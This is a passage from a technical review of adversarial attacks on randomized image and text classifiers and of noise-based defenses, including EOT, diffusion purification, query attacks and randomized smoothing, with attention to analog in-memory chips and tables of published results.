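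More averaging would not have solved this problem, because the average of many wrong gradients is usually wrong too. An attacker who calculates gradients on an inaccurate digital copy of an analog chip has the same problem. Roy and colleagues found something similar when their attack used a model of a different crossbar from the one under attack.

Sitawarin and colleagues then built a defense of their own, using only transformations with exact derivatives and tuning them for robustness. PGD with ordinary EOT left it 71% accurate on Imagenette, but their improved attack reduced accuracy to 6%. They attribute the difference to how much the gradients vary between draws. For a simple class of problems, the error of a noisy search after T steps is on the order of

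1/T + σ/√T

where σ measures the noise in the gradient. When the noise is large, the second term dominates, and halving σ is worth as much as taking four times as many steps.

One of their improvements was to average the network's scores before calculating the error, which gave less variable gradients than averaging the errors. Another was momentum, which averages across steps by carrying part of the direction of earlier steps into the current one. Their momentum method alone reduced accuracy to 23%, the other improvements without momentum reduced it to 51%, and all of them together reduced it to 6%. The improvements mattered much less on CIFAR-10, where accuracy was 34% under ordinary EOT and 30% under the new attack. An evaluation that uses ordinary EOT can therefore be nearly right for some defenses but greatly overestimate the robustness of others.

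### Attacks that average without EOT

In *On the Limitations of Stochastic Pre-processing Defenses* (2022), Gao, Shumailov and colleagues asked whether EOT had been necessary to break five defenses that others had broken with it. They repeated the published attacks with only one draw of the noise at each step, and adjusted the number and size of the steps. The table compares the attacks by the total number of gradients each calculated.

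| Defense | Gradients with EOT | Success with EOT | Gradients without EOT | Success without EOT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random image transformations | 30,000 | 100% | 1,000 | 99.0% |
| Random resizing and borders | 30,000 | 100% | 200 | 100% |
| Randomly switched-off neurons | 5,000 | 100% | 500 | 100% |
| Only the strongest neurons stay active | 100,000 | 100% | 40,000 | 98.4% |
| Statistical test for altered images | 4,000 | 100% | 4,000 | 96.1% |

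Ordinary attacks succeeded because taking many small steps has much the same effect as averaging the gradients. If a pixel's gradient has the right sign 54% of the time, then after 1,000 small steps, each with a new random draw, the pixel has moved a net distance of about 80 steps in the right direction, with a typical scatter of about 32. Wrong steps do little harm because later steps undo them. Gao and colleagues conclude that most of these defenses were not random enough to stop even attacks designed for deterministic networks.

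EOT did help against stronger noise. Gao and colleagues added Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of half the brightness range to ImageNet images, and tried to make the network give a particular wrong label. With a total of 1,000 gradients per image, the attack succeeded on 40.3% of images when it averaged ten gradients at each of 100 steps, and on 34.8% when it used one gradient at each of 1,000 steps. With half as much noise, PGD worked well without EOT if it took enough steps.

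Small steps may also fail if the draws differ too much from each other. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes systems that choose at random among several networks. When the networks had the same architecture, PGD without EOT found images that fooled all of them, but it did not work against a more diverse set. Read noise on a chip makes small changes to a single network, which is presumably closer to the same-architecture case.

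### A classifier with one input

Gao and colleagues also argue that a network has to learn to ignore a random defense's randomness to stay accurate, and that the better it does this, the less the randomness protects it. They illustrate the argument with a classifier whose input is a single number x. The two classes are equally common, and x is normally distributed with variance 1 and a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other. The best rule is to classify by the sign of x. An attacker can move x towards the wrong class by up to ε, which is 0.5 in the calculations below.

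Without a defense, the rule is right with probability Φ(1) = 84.1% before the attack and Φ(0.5) = 69.1% after it, where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is less than z. Of the points classified correctly before the attack, 69.1/84.1 = 82.2% are still classified correctly after it.

The defense adds random noise with mean 1 and variance 1 to x. The sum has variance 2 and is centered on 2 for the positive class and 0 for the negative class. If the classifier still predicts the class from the sign, its accuracy is the average of Φ(2/√2) and Φ(0), or 71.1%. Under attack, its accuracy falls to the average of Φ(1.5/√2) and Φ(−0.5/√2), or 60.9%. The classifier therefore keeps 60.9/71.1 = 85.7% of its accuracy under attack, which looks like an improvement.

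After retraining, the classifier subtracts the noise's mean of 1, and its accuracy rises to Φ(1/√2) = 76.0%, or Φ(0.5/√2) = 63.8% under attack. Running each input through the classifier many times and taking a majority vote then cancels the rest of the noise and restores the original rule.

| Classifier | Right before the attack | Right before and after | Survivors among those first right |
|---|---|---|---|
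| No noise | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |
| Noise, not retrained | 71.1% | 60.9% | 85.7% |
| Noise, retrained | 76.0% | 63.8% | 83.9% |
| Noise, retrained, majority vote | 84.1% | 69.1% | 82.2% |

The last two columns rank the classifiers in opposite orders. The noisy classifier that was not retrained has the highest survival rate but gets the fewest points right under attack. The survival rate makes it look better than it is, because the rate excludes points that the classifier already gets wrong without an attack. A fixed shift of 1 with no noise has the same effect, lowering accuracy to 73.9% and raising the survival rate to 84.1%.

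The calculation assumes the same noise before and after the attack, but an analog chip draws new read noise each time. If the two draws are independent, only about 72% of the retrained classifier's correct points stay correct after the attack, because new noise alone changes some answers. A conditional measure of this kind could therefore overstate or understate how well noise defends a chip.

Gao and colleagues proved that, in this simple setting, the protection always shrinks as training makes the classifier less sensitive to the noise. They saw the same pattern in real networks. After they trained an Imagenette classifier on images processed with up to six of BaRT's transformations, its accuracy rose above 90%, but attacks on it succeeded almost every time. With strong Gaussian noise, such training made it much easier to force a chosen wrong label, which had been nearly impossible before.

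Hardware-aware training similarly teaches networks for analog chips to tolerate errors in their weights. By Gao and colleagues' reasoning, the better this training works, the less the chip's noise should protect the network. The training may still make the network itself harder to fool, as it did in IBM's experiment.

### How IBM measured success

Lammie and colleagues also calculated their attack success rate only over images that the network classifies correctly without an attack, so that they could compare platforms with different accuracies. To check that the success rate did not depend on accuracy, they attacked a digital CIFAR-10 network at different stages of its training. They found the rate "sufficiently" independent, with notable changes only when accuracy was below 25%.

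That check does not rule out the effect in Gao and colleagues' example, because its low accuracy came from unfinished training rather than noise. But the lower accuracy itself probably had little effect in IBM's experiment, because the chip was only 2.3 points less accurate than the digital accelerator. If half of the accelerator's correctly classified images survived an attack, the chip would get more images right overall as long as at least 51.4% of its own survived. Lower accuracy on normal images could therefore explain only a very narrow gap between the two platforms.

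### How researchers test random defenses now

Much of the recent work concerns diffusion-based purification. This defense adds noise to an image and then uses an image-generating model to remove it, in the hope of removing any adversarial changes too. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (Yuezhang and Wei, 2025) reports that one such defense was first said to be 70.64% accurate under attack on CIFAR-10, but that two later evaluations measured about 46%.

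Calculating an exact gradient through the many steps of purification takes a lot of memory, so earlier attacks often used approximations. Du, Hill and Cai (2026), in *Memory Efficient Full-gradient Attacks (MEFA) Framework for Adversarial Defense Evaluations*, save the image after each step and recalculate the rest as needed. This roughly doubles the computing time but keeps memory use constant. They averaged 20 exact gradients per step and reduced the accuracy of one diffusion defense to 42.75%, compared with 61.57% for an earlier attack.

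The difference was larger for a defense that uses another kind of model to purify images in 1,500 random steps. Its original evaluation reported 54.9% accuracy, which Du and colleagues reduced to 6.08%. They replaced part of the model with a smoother version, but the modified model was still 49.8% accurate under an attack with approximate gradients. Most of the drop therefore came from calculating the gradients correctly, as with BaRT.

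They also found that a single run per image gives unreliable results. In three trials on the same 60 images, accuracy under attack was 48%, 57% and 58%. When they averaged the outputs of 50 runs for each image, accuracy was 55%, 57% and 58%. But averaging the outputs changes what the test measures. Against attacks with a different limit on changes to the image, one diffusion defense was 70% accurate with single runs and 78% accurate with averaged outputs. For a chip that answers after one run, the relevant figure is the average accuracy of many separate runs.

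In *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense*, Zhang, Schlarmann and colleagues (2024) first investigated why attacks on the defense failed. The defense combines noisy copies of an image at several resolutions. The researchers plotted how the network's error changed around an image and found a surface full of spikes. When they reused the same random numbers for every run, most of the spikes disappeared, which showed that the randomness had caused those spikes.

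The defense was 61.8% accurate on CIFAR-10 under a standard set of attacks, but only about 11% accurate under the best attacks by Zhang and colleagues. Replacing the defense's unusual voting rule with a simple average while generating the adversarial images lowered accuracy by 21 points. Adding EOT initially lowered it by only another five points, and further changes, including more steps and more draws, produced the rest of the drop. Zhang and colleagues also attacked images that the network had first misclassified, because a random network may classify the same image correctly on the next run.

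Attack code can also contain errors. A programming mistake in an earlier version of the same evaluation allowed changes to the images ten times larger than the limit. Zhang and colleagues now save the altered images and check them with a separate program.

*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (September 2026) is an example of how designers currently test their defenses. It uses attacks of 10 to 100 steps, with five gradients per step and five random starting points, and accuracy falls from 79.80% to 76.10% as the number of steps increases. The tests also include an attack that uses no gradients, as well as adversarial images built on another network. Five gradients per step may be too few, since Zhang and colleagues saw attacks improve up to about 100. Withstanding standard attacks is also weak evidence that a defense works. One such attack, designed for random defenses, left Sitawarin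 and colleagues' defense with 89% accuracy, while their own attack reduced it to 6%.

### Testing with the randomness fixed

Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*, advise designers to avoid randomness where they can and to evaluate versions of a defense whose random numbers are fixed. Yuezhang and Wei fixed the random numbers in diffusion-based purification, using the same ones to build the adversarial image and to test it. The table gives the accuracy under attack. The attacks on ImageNet used approximate gradients.

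| Images | New randomness, no EOT | New randomness, EOT | Fixed randomness |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 71.9% | 59.3% | 23.7% |
| ImageNet | 63.7% | 59.0% | 29.5% |

Yuezhang and Wei count only the accuracy in the last column as genuine robustness. They attribute the rest to attackers not knowing which random numbers the defense will use. *Towards Understanding the Robustness of Diffusion-Based Purification* (2024) similarly reports that most of the robustness disappeared only when the attacker knew all the random values.

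EOT left so much of the protection in place because it optimizes a change to work on average across draws, while the resulting image has to fool the network on a single draw. In this defense, the most effective change differed greatly from draw to draw, with a correlation of only 0.08 between the best changes for two different draws. The change found with EOT had a correlation of 0.17 with the best change for a given draw. The random numbers also caused about 170 times as much variance in the purified image as small changes to the input did.

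Whether this protection is real depends on the attacker. Athalye and colleagues assume that even a white-box attacker cannot know the random draw in advance, and nobody can predict a chip's read noise. An attacker who gets one attempt faces an unpredictable draw, so 23.7% is too pessimistic for that case. But 59.3% may be too optimistic, because a better attack could find input changes that work on more draws. Du and colleagues reduced a similar defense to about 35% accuracy without holding the randomness fixed.

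Random defenses for language models pose the same difficulty. *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* (2025) describes an attack that left most of the deterministic defenses it was tested on with almost no robustness, but defenses that randomly replace words or characters remained more than 60% robust. The paper treats this figure as a loose upper limit on their true robustness and recommends also calculating a guaranteed minimum.

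### Noise on the image and noise inside a chip

Most of these findings concern digital changes to the image before it reaches the network. This is true of BaRT, diffusion-based purification and Gao and colleagues' experiments on the drawbacks of retraining. The main exception is stochastic activation pruning, which adds randomness inside every layer, as an analog chip does. It failed against attacks with and without EOT.

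The formula behind EOT applies wherever the noise enters, but the other results may not. In Gao and colleagues' example, adding noise to the input is the same as adding it to the final score, so a majority vote restores the undefended classifier exactly. In a deep network, averaging does not necessarily restore the noise-free network.

The attackers in these studies could also calculate a gradient for each draw, whereas IBM's researchers had to use a digital copy of the chip. The failures of early attacks on BaRT suggest that mistakes in such a copy can hinder an attack more than the noise does.

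Tests with fixed randomness are possible only in simulation, since nobody can make a chip repeat its read noise. Researchers could run such a test on IBM's chip model by using the same simulated read noise to build each adversarial image and to test it. They could also measure whether the best changes to an image are similar across noise draws. If they are, EOT should work much better on analog noise than it did on purification.

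## Attacks that see only a noisy model's answers

An attacker who sees only the model's answers has no gradients and can reduce the noise only by repeating queries. Noise should therefore protect better against this attacker than against one with gradients. Tests on digital networks with added noise mostly support this, although many of them used attacks designed for networks without noise.

### Finding a boundary from labels

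An attacker who sees only labels can start with the image to alter and another image that the network puts in a different class. The label changes somewhere on the line between them. The attacker finds that point by binary search, asking for the label of the halfway image, keeping the half in which the label changes, and repeating. Ten queries narrow the position to about a thousandth of the line. The attacker then tests nearby images to learn which way the boundary between the classes slopes, and follows it to a point closer to the original image.

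Binary search never checks an answer twice, so one wrong label can make it discard the half that contains the boundary and search the wrong half from then on. If 5% of labels are wrong, the chance of ten correct answers in a row is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If an attack repeats the search 30 times, at least one search will almost certainly go wrong.

The simplest remedy is to send each query three times and take the majority answer. If errors are independent, this lowers the error rate from 5% to 0.7% and raises the chance of an error-free search to 93%, but it triples the number of queries.

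### An attack built for noisy labels

In *PopSkipJump*, Simon-Gabriel, Sheikh and Krause (2021) measured how much wrong labels hinder an attack. They took a network that recognizes the handwritten digits of MNIST, a standard test set, and replaced a random share of its output labels with wrong ones. They compared HopSkipJump, a well-known label attack for deterministic networks, with PopSkipJump, their own version, which estimates how noisy the answers are and adjusts the number of queries accordingly. The table gives the median size of the change each attack needed, with the median number of queries in brackets.

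| Labels replaced | HopSkipJump | HopSkipJump with three votes | PopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.006 (12,844) | 0.005 (38,532) | 0.006 (14,270) |
| 5% | 0.022 (13,333) | 0.007 (42,009) | 0.006 (17,856) |
| 10% | 0.036 (13,108) | 0.013 (40,813) | 0.006 (17,931) |

With 5% of labels replaced, HopSkipJump needed changes almost four times as large as without noise. Voting removed most of that increase at 5%, but at 10% the changes were still about twice as large as without noise. The older boundary attack failed at 5%, where its changes became more than 30 times larger and voting did not help. PopSkipJump found equally small changes at every noise level and needed only about 25% more queries.

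The attacker needs few extra queries because occasional wrong labels barely weaken the signal. If a share ε of answers is wrong in each direction, the average answer changes only 1 − 2ε times as much across the boundary, so by the square-root law the attacker needs 1/(1 − 2ε)² times as many queries. That is 1.2 times as many when ε is 5% and 1.6 times as many when it is 10%. The measured increase at 10% was lower, probably because some replacements swapped one wrong class for another, which doesn't affect the attack.

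Real noise is harder to deal with because most of its errors occur near the boundary. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues therefore also tested four kinds of randomness that behave this way: noise on the image, randomly switched-off neurons, random cropping, and drawing the label at random from the network's own probabilities. On 500 images each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, PopSkipJump found changes about as small as HopSkipJump finds on the same networks without randomness. They conclude that such defenses offer "almost no extra robustness" against label attacks.

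That conclusion doesn't account for the number of queries. At high noise levels, an attack on one image could take a million queries, about 70 times as many as on the noise-free MNIST network, and Simon-Gabriel and colleagues acknowledge that the feasibility of such attacks depends largely on the noise level. They also measured only the change needed to make the right and wrong labels equally likely. An image altered by that amount fools the network on only about half of its runs, so an attacker with a single attempt would need a somewhat larger change.

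Their formula for the number of queries depends on the width of the zone around a noisy boundary where the label shifts gradually from mostly one class to mostly the other. If this zone is narrow compared with the spread of the attacker's test images, the noise adds almost no queries. Once the zone is much wider than that spread, doubling its width quadruples the number of queries. The zone widens roughly in proportion to the noise, so strong noise follows the same square rule as hiding in power analysis, while weak noise may have no effect.

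The number of queries needed also depends on the attack. On networks that draw their labels at random, HopSkipJump with voting needed several orders of magnitude more queries to match PopSkipJump, even at low noise. An evaluation that relies on plain voting could therefore greatly overestimate how many queries it takes to overcome a noisy defense.

### Comparing noisy scores

Attacks that see scores usually work like Square, which keeps each small change to the input that narrows the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class. Each decision compares noisy scores from before and after the change, and the difference the change makes may be much smaller than the noise.

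If a useful change lowers the score by a tenth of the noise's standard deviation, an attacker who gets one answer per image wrongly rejects the change 47% of the time, which is close to chance. Averaging 100 answers per image reduces this to 24%, and averaging 1,000 reduces it to about 1%.

Larger changes to the image usually move the score further, so noise should hinder attacks that make large changes less than attacks that make small ones. Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) report results consistent with this in *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*. They added weak noise to CIFAR-10 images before classification, which lowered accuracy by 1%, and allowed each attack 1,000 queries. The table shows the attack success rates.

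| Attack and limit on its changes | No noise | Noise on the image |
|---|---|---|
| Bandit, small total change | 82.7% | 11.6% |
| Square, small total change | 87.8% | 24.9% |
| Square, up to 5% of the brightness range per pixel | 99.4% | 80.5% |
| BruSLe, replaces a limited number of pixels | 79.8% | 82.9% |

Bandit estimates the gradient from very small changes, and the noise stopped most of its attacks. Square did much better when it could change every pixel by up to 5%, which allows a total change nearly three times as large. The noise did not hinder BruSLe at all. A single figure for how well noise protects a network can therefore be misleading unless it comes from the attack that noise hinders least.

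### Noise in the hidden layers

Adding noise inside a digital network is the closest equivalent to running it on an analog chip. Nguyen, Lao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Robustness of Randomized Feature Defense Against Query-Based Adversarial Attacks*, added fresh Gaussian noise to the values passing between layers. In one test they added enough noise to lower a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 97.66% to 95.21%, then let attackers average five or ten answers for each image they tried. The table shows the classifier's accuracy under three score attacks.

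| Noise | Answers averaged | Total queries | Square | SignHunt | NES |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1,000 | 0.8% | 3.7% | 71.7% |
| Hidden layers | 1 | 1,000 | 54.5% | 35.1% | 91.8% |
| Hidden layers | 10 | 1,000 | 37.3% | 21.5% | 94.0% |
| Hidden layers | 5 | 5,000 | 40.4% | 16.4% | 90.8% |
| Hidden layers | 10 | 10,000 | 21.1% | 11.3% | 90.4% |

Averaging made Square and SignHunt more effective even when the total stayed at 1,000 queries. The attacks took only a tenth as many steps but made fewer mistakes. Extra queries without averaging seem to have helped much less. In a separate test with similar noise, the classifier was still 52.8% accurate after Square had made 10,000 single queries.

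Averaging ten answers did not remove the protection completely. With 10,000 queries, the averaging attacker could try as many changes as an ordinary attacker with 1,000, but the classifier kept 21.1% accuracy under Square, compared with 0.8% without noise. Some protection would be expected to remain, because averaging ten answers reduces the noise only by a factor of about three. Nguyen and colleagues did not report results for more than ten answers in this comparison, so it does not show how much accuracy would remain if the attacker averaged more.

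The location of the noise also mattered. In another network, VGG19, noise on the image and noise in the hidden layers reduced normal accuracy by the same amount. Against the Square attack, with ten answers averaged and 10,000 queries, accuracy was 3.2% with noise on the image and 23.1% with noise in the hidden layers. Nguyen and colleagues explain that the defense depends on how strongly the noise moves the score compared with the attacker's own change. The advantage of hidden-layer noise is encouraging for analog chips, whose noise arises in the layers themselves, although a chip designer has less freedom to choose the best layers for it.

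Nguyen and colleagues also found that noise protects well against attackers who see only labels. Under an attack called SignFlip, VGG19 was 6.4% accurate without noise and 76.5% accurate with noise in its hidden layers. But SignFlip was designed for deterministic networks, and the tests with averaging covered only score attacks, so the result does not show how the network would fare against a label attack that allows for noise. The result resembles HopSkipJump's failure on MNIST and need not contradict the results of Simon-Gabriel and colleagues.

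### A text classifier with a query budget

*Fooling the Textual Fooler via Randomizing Latent Representations* (Hoang, Nguyen and colleagues, 2023) applies a similar defense, AdvFooler, to language models that classify text. Many attacks on such models rank words by how much the score changes when each is removed or masked, then replace the highest-ranked ones with synonyms. Noise scrambles the ranking, so the attacker wastes queries on words that hardly affect the score.

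The defense lowered accuracy on unattacked text by at most about 1.5 points for BERT, a widely used language model. The attacker could make up to 50 queries for each word or word fragment in the text. The table shows BERT's accuracy under the TextBugger attack.

| Texts | No defense | Defense, single answers | Defense, averaged answers, same budget | Defense, averaged answers, ten times the budget |
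|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 35.2% | 50.1% | 72.2% | 40.5% |
| Film reviews | 9.2% | 42.4% | 59.5% | 38.6% |

With the same query budget, averaging made the text attack less effective, whereas it had made Square and SignHunt more effective. This is probably because the text attack has to measure every word before it can replace any. Averaging multiplies the number of queries needed for that stage, and Hoang and colleagues found that the attacker ran out of queries before finding an adversarial text.

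With ten times the query budget, averaging removed about two thirds of the protection for news articles but only about a tenth for film reviews. Hoang and colleagues conclude that averaging has limited practical value against their defense. But they also write that an attacker who repeats the measurements would on average get importance scores similar to those of the undefended model. More queries should therefore weaken the defense further, though the test does not show how many would be needed for film reviews.

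In label attacks on AdvFooler, noise can mislead the attacker into stopping at a text that the model misclassified only because of one particular draw of the noise. Hoang and colleagues ran each supposedly successful text five more times, a check the attacker had not made, and used the most common label. By this measure, accuracy under a label attack on BERT rose from 58.3% without noise to 85.7% with the strongest noise they tried.

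### Replacing noise with fixed distortions

Designers of recent defenses see noise's vulnerability to averaging as a serious weakness. Javeri and colleagues argued in October 2026 that random defenses do not stop an attacker who averages or makes more queries. Their defense distorts the scores in a fixed way that misdirects the attacker, so averaging only uses up queries. On one ImageNet classifier, averaging ten answers lowered the Square attack's success rate from 33.8% to 24.0%.

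Fu, Guo and Luo (2026), in *Dashed Line Defense*, likewise chose a fixed distortion, with sudden jumps that make it hard for an attacker to tell whether a change has helped. They analyzed a random version to simplify their proofs. They warn that this version is easier to bypass, although the two performed almost equally well in their tests.

The same tests show that simple noise still works against attackers who do not average. Fu and colleagues added weak noise to ImageNet images and allowed the Square attack 2,500 queries. Under this attack, three classifiers were 2% to 15% accurate without a defense and 46% to 71% accurate with the noise. Three modified versions of Square sometimes accepted changes that seemed unhelpful or reversed direction. None of them averaged repeated answers, and none did better than the standard version against this noise.

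Fixed distortions of the scores leave the label unchanged, so they offer no protection against an attacker who ignores the scores. Analog noise in a chip does not have this weakness because it affects both the scores and the label.

### How much noise adds to the cost

*Random Logit Scaling* (Dashtbani, Dousti Gandomani and Sadeghzadeh, 2026) gives the clearest comparison of how many queries an attack needs. Without a defense, Square fooled the paper's CIFAR-10 classifier on every image the classifier had labeled correctly, after an average of 115 queries. The paper then tested several kinds of noise against a version of Square that averaged ten answers at each step and could make up to 10,000 queries. The last column is the average number of queries in successful attacks divided by 115.

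| Where the noise enters | Loss of normal accuracy | Attack success rate | Queries per success | Increase in cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, weaker noise | 0.78 points | 82.7% | 1,829 | 16 times |
| Image, stronger noise | 3.44 points | 74.2% | 2,458 | 21 times |
| Final scores | 0.44 points | 69.9% | 2,380 | 21 times |
| Hidden layer | 0.64 points | 71.6% | 3,539 | 31 times |

These factors leave out the 17% to 30% of images on which the attack failed, so fooling every image would take more queries. But the factors may be too high for the images the attack did fool, because averaging ten answers at every step can use more queries than necessary. Against the weaker image noise, an attack using up to 10,000 single queries succeeded on 89.8% of images, more than with averaging. It took 310 queries per success, less than three times as many as against the undefended model. Many small steps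 can average out noise without averaging at each step, as they did in gradient attacks. It is unclear why single queries worked much less well for Nguyen and colleagues, who used a different network and put the noise in different places.

Dashtbani and colleagues also propose a stronger random defense, which multiplies all of a network's internal scores by the same random factor before converting them to probabilities. This never changes the label, so the factor can vary widely, from 0.5 to 1,000 in one version. Averaging ten answers raised the Square attack's success rate against that version only from 36.3% to 42.5%. The researchers concede that enough repeats could remove the effect of the randomness. An analog chip's own noise cannot vary the scores this much without also changing labels.

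In the table, doubling the noise on the image more than quadrupled the loss of accuracy but reduced the attack's success rate by less than nine points. A designer cannot force attackers to make thousands of times as many queries by adding noise of this kind.

The published increases in queries range from almost nothing, when a few labels are wrong at random, to roughly 70 times for label attacks on very noisy networks. These increases matter mainly to attackers who pay for each query. At one dollar per thousand answers, fooling a service on one image would cost about 12 cents at 115 queries, $3.54 at 3,539 and $1,000 at a million. Someone who owns a chip that classifies 10,000 images a second could make a million queries in under two minutes.

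None of these measurements comes from an analog chip. IBM's OnePixel attack on its analog chip is comparable to the tests here that didn't use averaging, so repeating each query and averaging the answers might have raised the attack's success rate.

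## Whether the averaged network is itself robust

Averaging defeats hiding on a cryptographic chip because the average depends on the key the attacker wants. An attacker who averages a noisy classifier's answers learns only how the classifier behaves on average, and still has to find a small change to the input that fools it. If no such change exists, averaging helps the attacker little.

### Defining the averaged network

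Let f(x, r) be the scores that a network gives image x when its noise takes the values r. The averaged network is

F(x) = E[f(x, r)]

where E is the average over all possible draws of the noise. Hill, Mitchell and Zhu (2020), in *Stochastic Security*, use this definition for defenses that alter the image at random before classifying it. They point out that F is deterministic even though every run is random. Nobody can calculate F exactly for a large network, but the mean of enough runs comes as close to it as desired. On an analog chip, r covers only the fresh noise. Programming errors belong to f, so each chip has its own averaged network.

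Averaging scores and taking a majority vote on labels can give different answers. Suppose the right class leads by 1 point in nine runs out of ten and trails by 20 points in the tenth. It wins the vote nine to one, but its average lead is 0.9 − 2 = −1.1, so F outputs the wrong class.

Hill and colleagues argue that evaluators should judge a random defense by F, because with only a few runs an image can look adversarial by chance. The labels of some images varied when they averaged about 10 runs but were consistently right when they averaged about 150. Their own defense, the 1,500-step purification method, shows that an averaged network can be easy to fool, since Du and colleagues later broke it almost completely.

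### How noise can smooth a boundary

Noise can make the averaged network harder to fool than the same network without noise. Suppose a network classifies an image correctly, but moving the image by a distance of 0.3 to 0.5 in some direction takes it into a thin region with the wrong label. Without noise, a move of 0.4 fools the network. If the defender adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1 along that direction, only about 8% of the noisy copies of the moved image land in the thin region. The other 92% get the right label, so the majority vote is correct.

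Noise does not help in this way if the boundary is straight. An image on the correct side stays there in more than half of the noise draws, so the vote gives the same label as the network without noise. *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proves this for two-class linear classifiers. For the same reason, a majority vote restored the original rule in Gao and colleagues' example with a single input.

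Analog errors may also improve a network's decision boundaries. That would fit the IBM simulation by Lammie and colleagues in which fixed errors protected the network about as well as fresh noise did.

### Randomized smoothing

Randomized smoothing turns this effect into a guarantee. The defender adds independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every pixel, classifies the noisy copy, repeats this many times and returns the most common label. Other researchers had already proposed the method, but Cohen and colleagues proved the strongest guarantee that the label probabilities alone can support.

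Let p₁ be the probability of the most common label and p₂ that of the runner-up. No change to the image smaller than

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p₁) − Φ⁻¹(p₂))

can alter the result of the vote. Here Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard normal variable stays below with probability p, so Φ⁻¹(0.9) is 1.28. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, with brightness running from 0 to 1.

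Suppose σ is 0.5, and 90% of the noisy copies get the right label while the other 10% all get the same wrong one. Then R is 0.25 × (1.28 + 1.28) = 0.64. A change of that size could alter 100 pixels by about 16 brightness levels each, out of 255. If 99% of the copies get the right label, R rises to 1.16.

The proof is based on the worst-case classifier. Moving an image by a distance d moves its whole cloud of noisy copies by d. Among all two-class classifiers that label 90% of the original cloud correctly, the one whose accuracy drops most has a straight boundary at right angles to the move. Its accuracy falls to Φ(1.28 − d/σ), which is 61% when d is 0.5 and 50% when d is 0.64. Every other such classifier does at least as well, so the correct label keeps its majority up to that distance.

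This argument holds however the attacker finds the change. Even an attacker who knows every weight and has measured the label probabilities with a billion queries cannot alter the vote with a change smaller than R. Averaging therefore does not invalidate the certificate, because the certificate already applies to the averaged network.

However, the attacker must not be able to predict the noise. Lucas and colleagues note that the certificate no longer holds if the defender reuses a fixed set of random numbers that the attacker knows, because the attacker can tailor the change to those numbers. *Machine Learning needs Better Randomness Standards* (2023) examines attacks on randomized smoothing through the random number generator. Physical noise would help here because nobody can reproduce its draws.

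The certified radius grows as the network gets better at classifying noisy images. This doesn't contradict Gao and colleagues, who found that random defenses protect less as networks learn to ignore the randomness. They measured how much the randomness hinders an attacker, whereas the certificate measures how far an image is from the boundary of the averaged classifier. The averaged classifier can therefore become harder to fool even as the network becomes more predictable from run to run.

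### What a certificate costs

Large radii require strong noise, which makes images harder to classify. The table shows Cohen and colleagues' ImageNet results with the best noise level they found for each radius.

| Radius | Accuracy without an attack | Correct and certified at this radius | Noise σ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 49% | 0.25 |
| 1.0 | 57% | 37% | 0.50 |
| 2.0 | 57% | 19% | 0.50 |
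| 3.0 | 44% | 12% | 1.00 |

A change of size 1.0 is small for a photograph with about 50,000 pixels. It could alter 1,000 of them by 8 brightness levels each. *Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun et al., 2026) lets the noise level vary between images and reports improvements of 8.6% to 17.1% on ImageNet, depending on the radius.

The defender also has to estimate the label probabilities by sampling. Cohen and colleagues used 100,000 noisy copies per image, which took 15 seconds for each CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds for each ImageNet image on a graphics processor. They accepted a 0.1% chance that a certificate would be wrong. At that confidence level, 100 unanimous answers certify a radius of only 1.5σ, and 100,000 certify about 3.8σ.

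Classifying an image without certifying it takes fewer runs. With 100 noisy copies, the ImageNet classifier needed 0.15 seconds but gave no answer for 12% of images because the vote was too close. With 10,000 copies, it gave no answer for 1%. An attacker can also cause these failures by finding a change that makes the vote close without altering the winner.

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) speeds up certification and tests it on small digital computers, including a Raspberry Pi 4. An analog chip could also repeat its runs quickly, but 100 runs per image would use about 100 times as much energy as a single run, and saving energy is a main reason to build analog chips.

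### Noise inside an analog chip

Cohen and colleagues' theorem allows the base classifier to be random. A designer could therefore add Gaussian noise to each image digitally, classify the noisy copies on an analog chip, and get a valid certificate, as long as the chip's behavior did not change during the sampling. Only the added noise would count towards σ. The chip's own noise would probably shrink the certified radius by making the chip output the right label less often.

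To use the chip's noise instead, the designer would have to know how that noise compares with the effect of a change to the image. Suppose one layer's outputs contain Gaussian noise, and the theorem gives a radius of 0.64 for changes to those outputs. If the layers up to that point can amplify a change to the image tenfold, the guaranteed radius for the image is 0.064. Noise in the weights causes a further problem. The chip multiplies this noise by the input, so changing the image also changes the noise, but the theorem assumes that the noise has the same distribution for the original and changed images.

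Real device noise also has a different form from the noise in the theorem. *Transforming memristor noises into computational innovations* (Ding, Ren and colleagues, 2025) attributes much of the read noise in memristors to 1/f noise and random telegraph noise, in which a device jumps between a few conductance levels. Summing the currents of many devices brings the total closer to a Gaussian distribution, but the errors in successive readings can still be correlated. *Resource-Efficient and Robust Inference of Deep and Bayesian Neural Networks* (2025) describes noise on analog hardware that varies with temperature, so a designer could not rely on a constant σ either.

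As of late 2026, no published study appears to certify a classifier using the noise of an analog in-memory chip. Ding and colleagues mainly review uses of memristor noise in optimization, security, random-number generation and certain kinds of neural network.

### Certificates based on quantum noise

Researchers in quantum computing have come closer to using hardware noise to certify robustness. *Quantum noise protects quantum classifiers against adversaries* (2020) derives a guarantee from depolarizing noise, which with some probability replaces a quantum state with a completely random one. According to the survey *Quantum Adversarial Machine Learning* (2026), the number of classes is the only detail of the classifier that affects this guarantee. *Certified Robustness of Quantum Classifiers against Adversarial Examples through Quantum Noise* (2022) derives a guarantee from random rotations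 and tests it in simulations with noise from a seven-qubit IBM device. *QUPID* (2026), a system for detecting anomalies in power grids, combines deliberately added classical noise with quantum noise.

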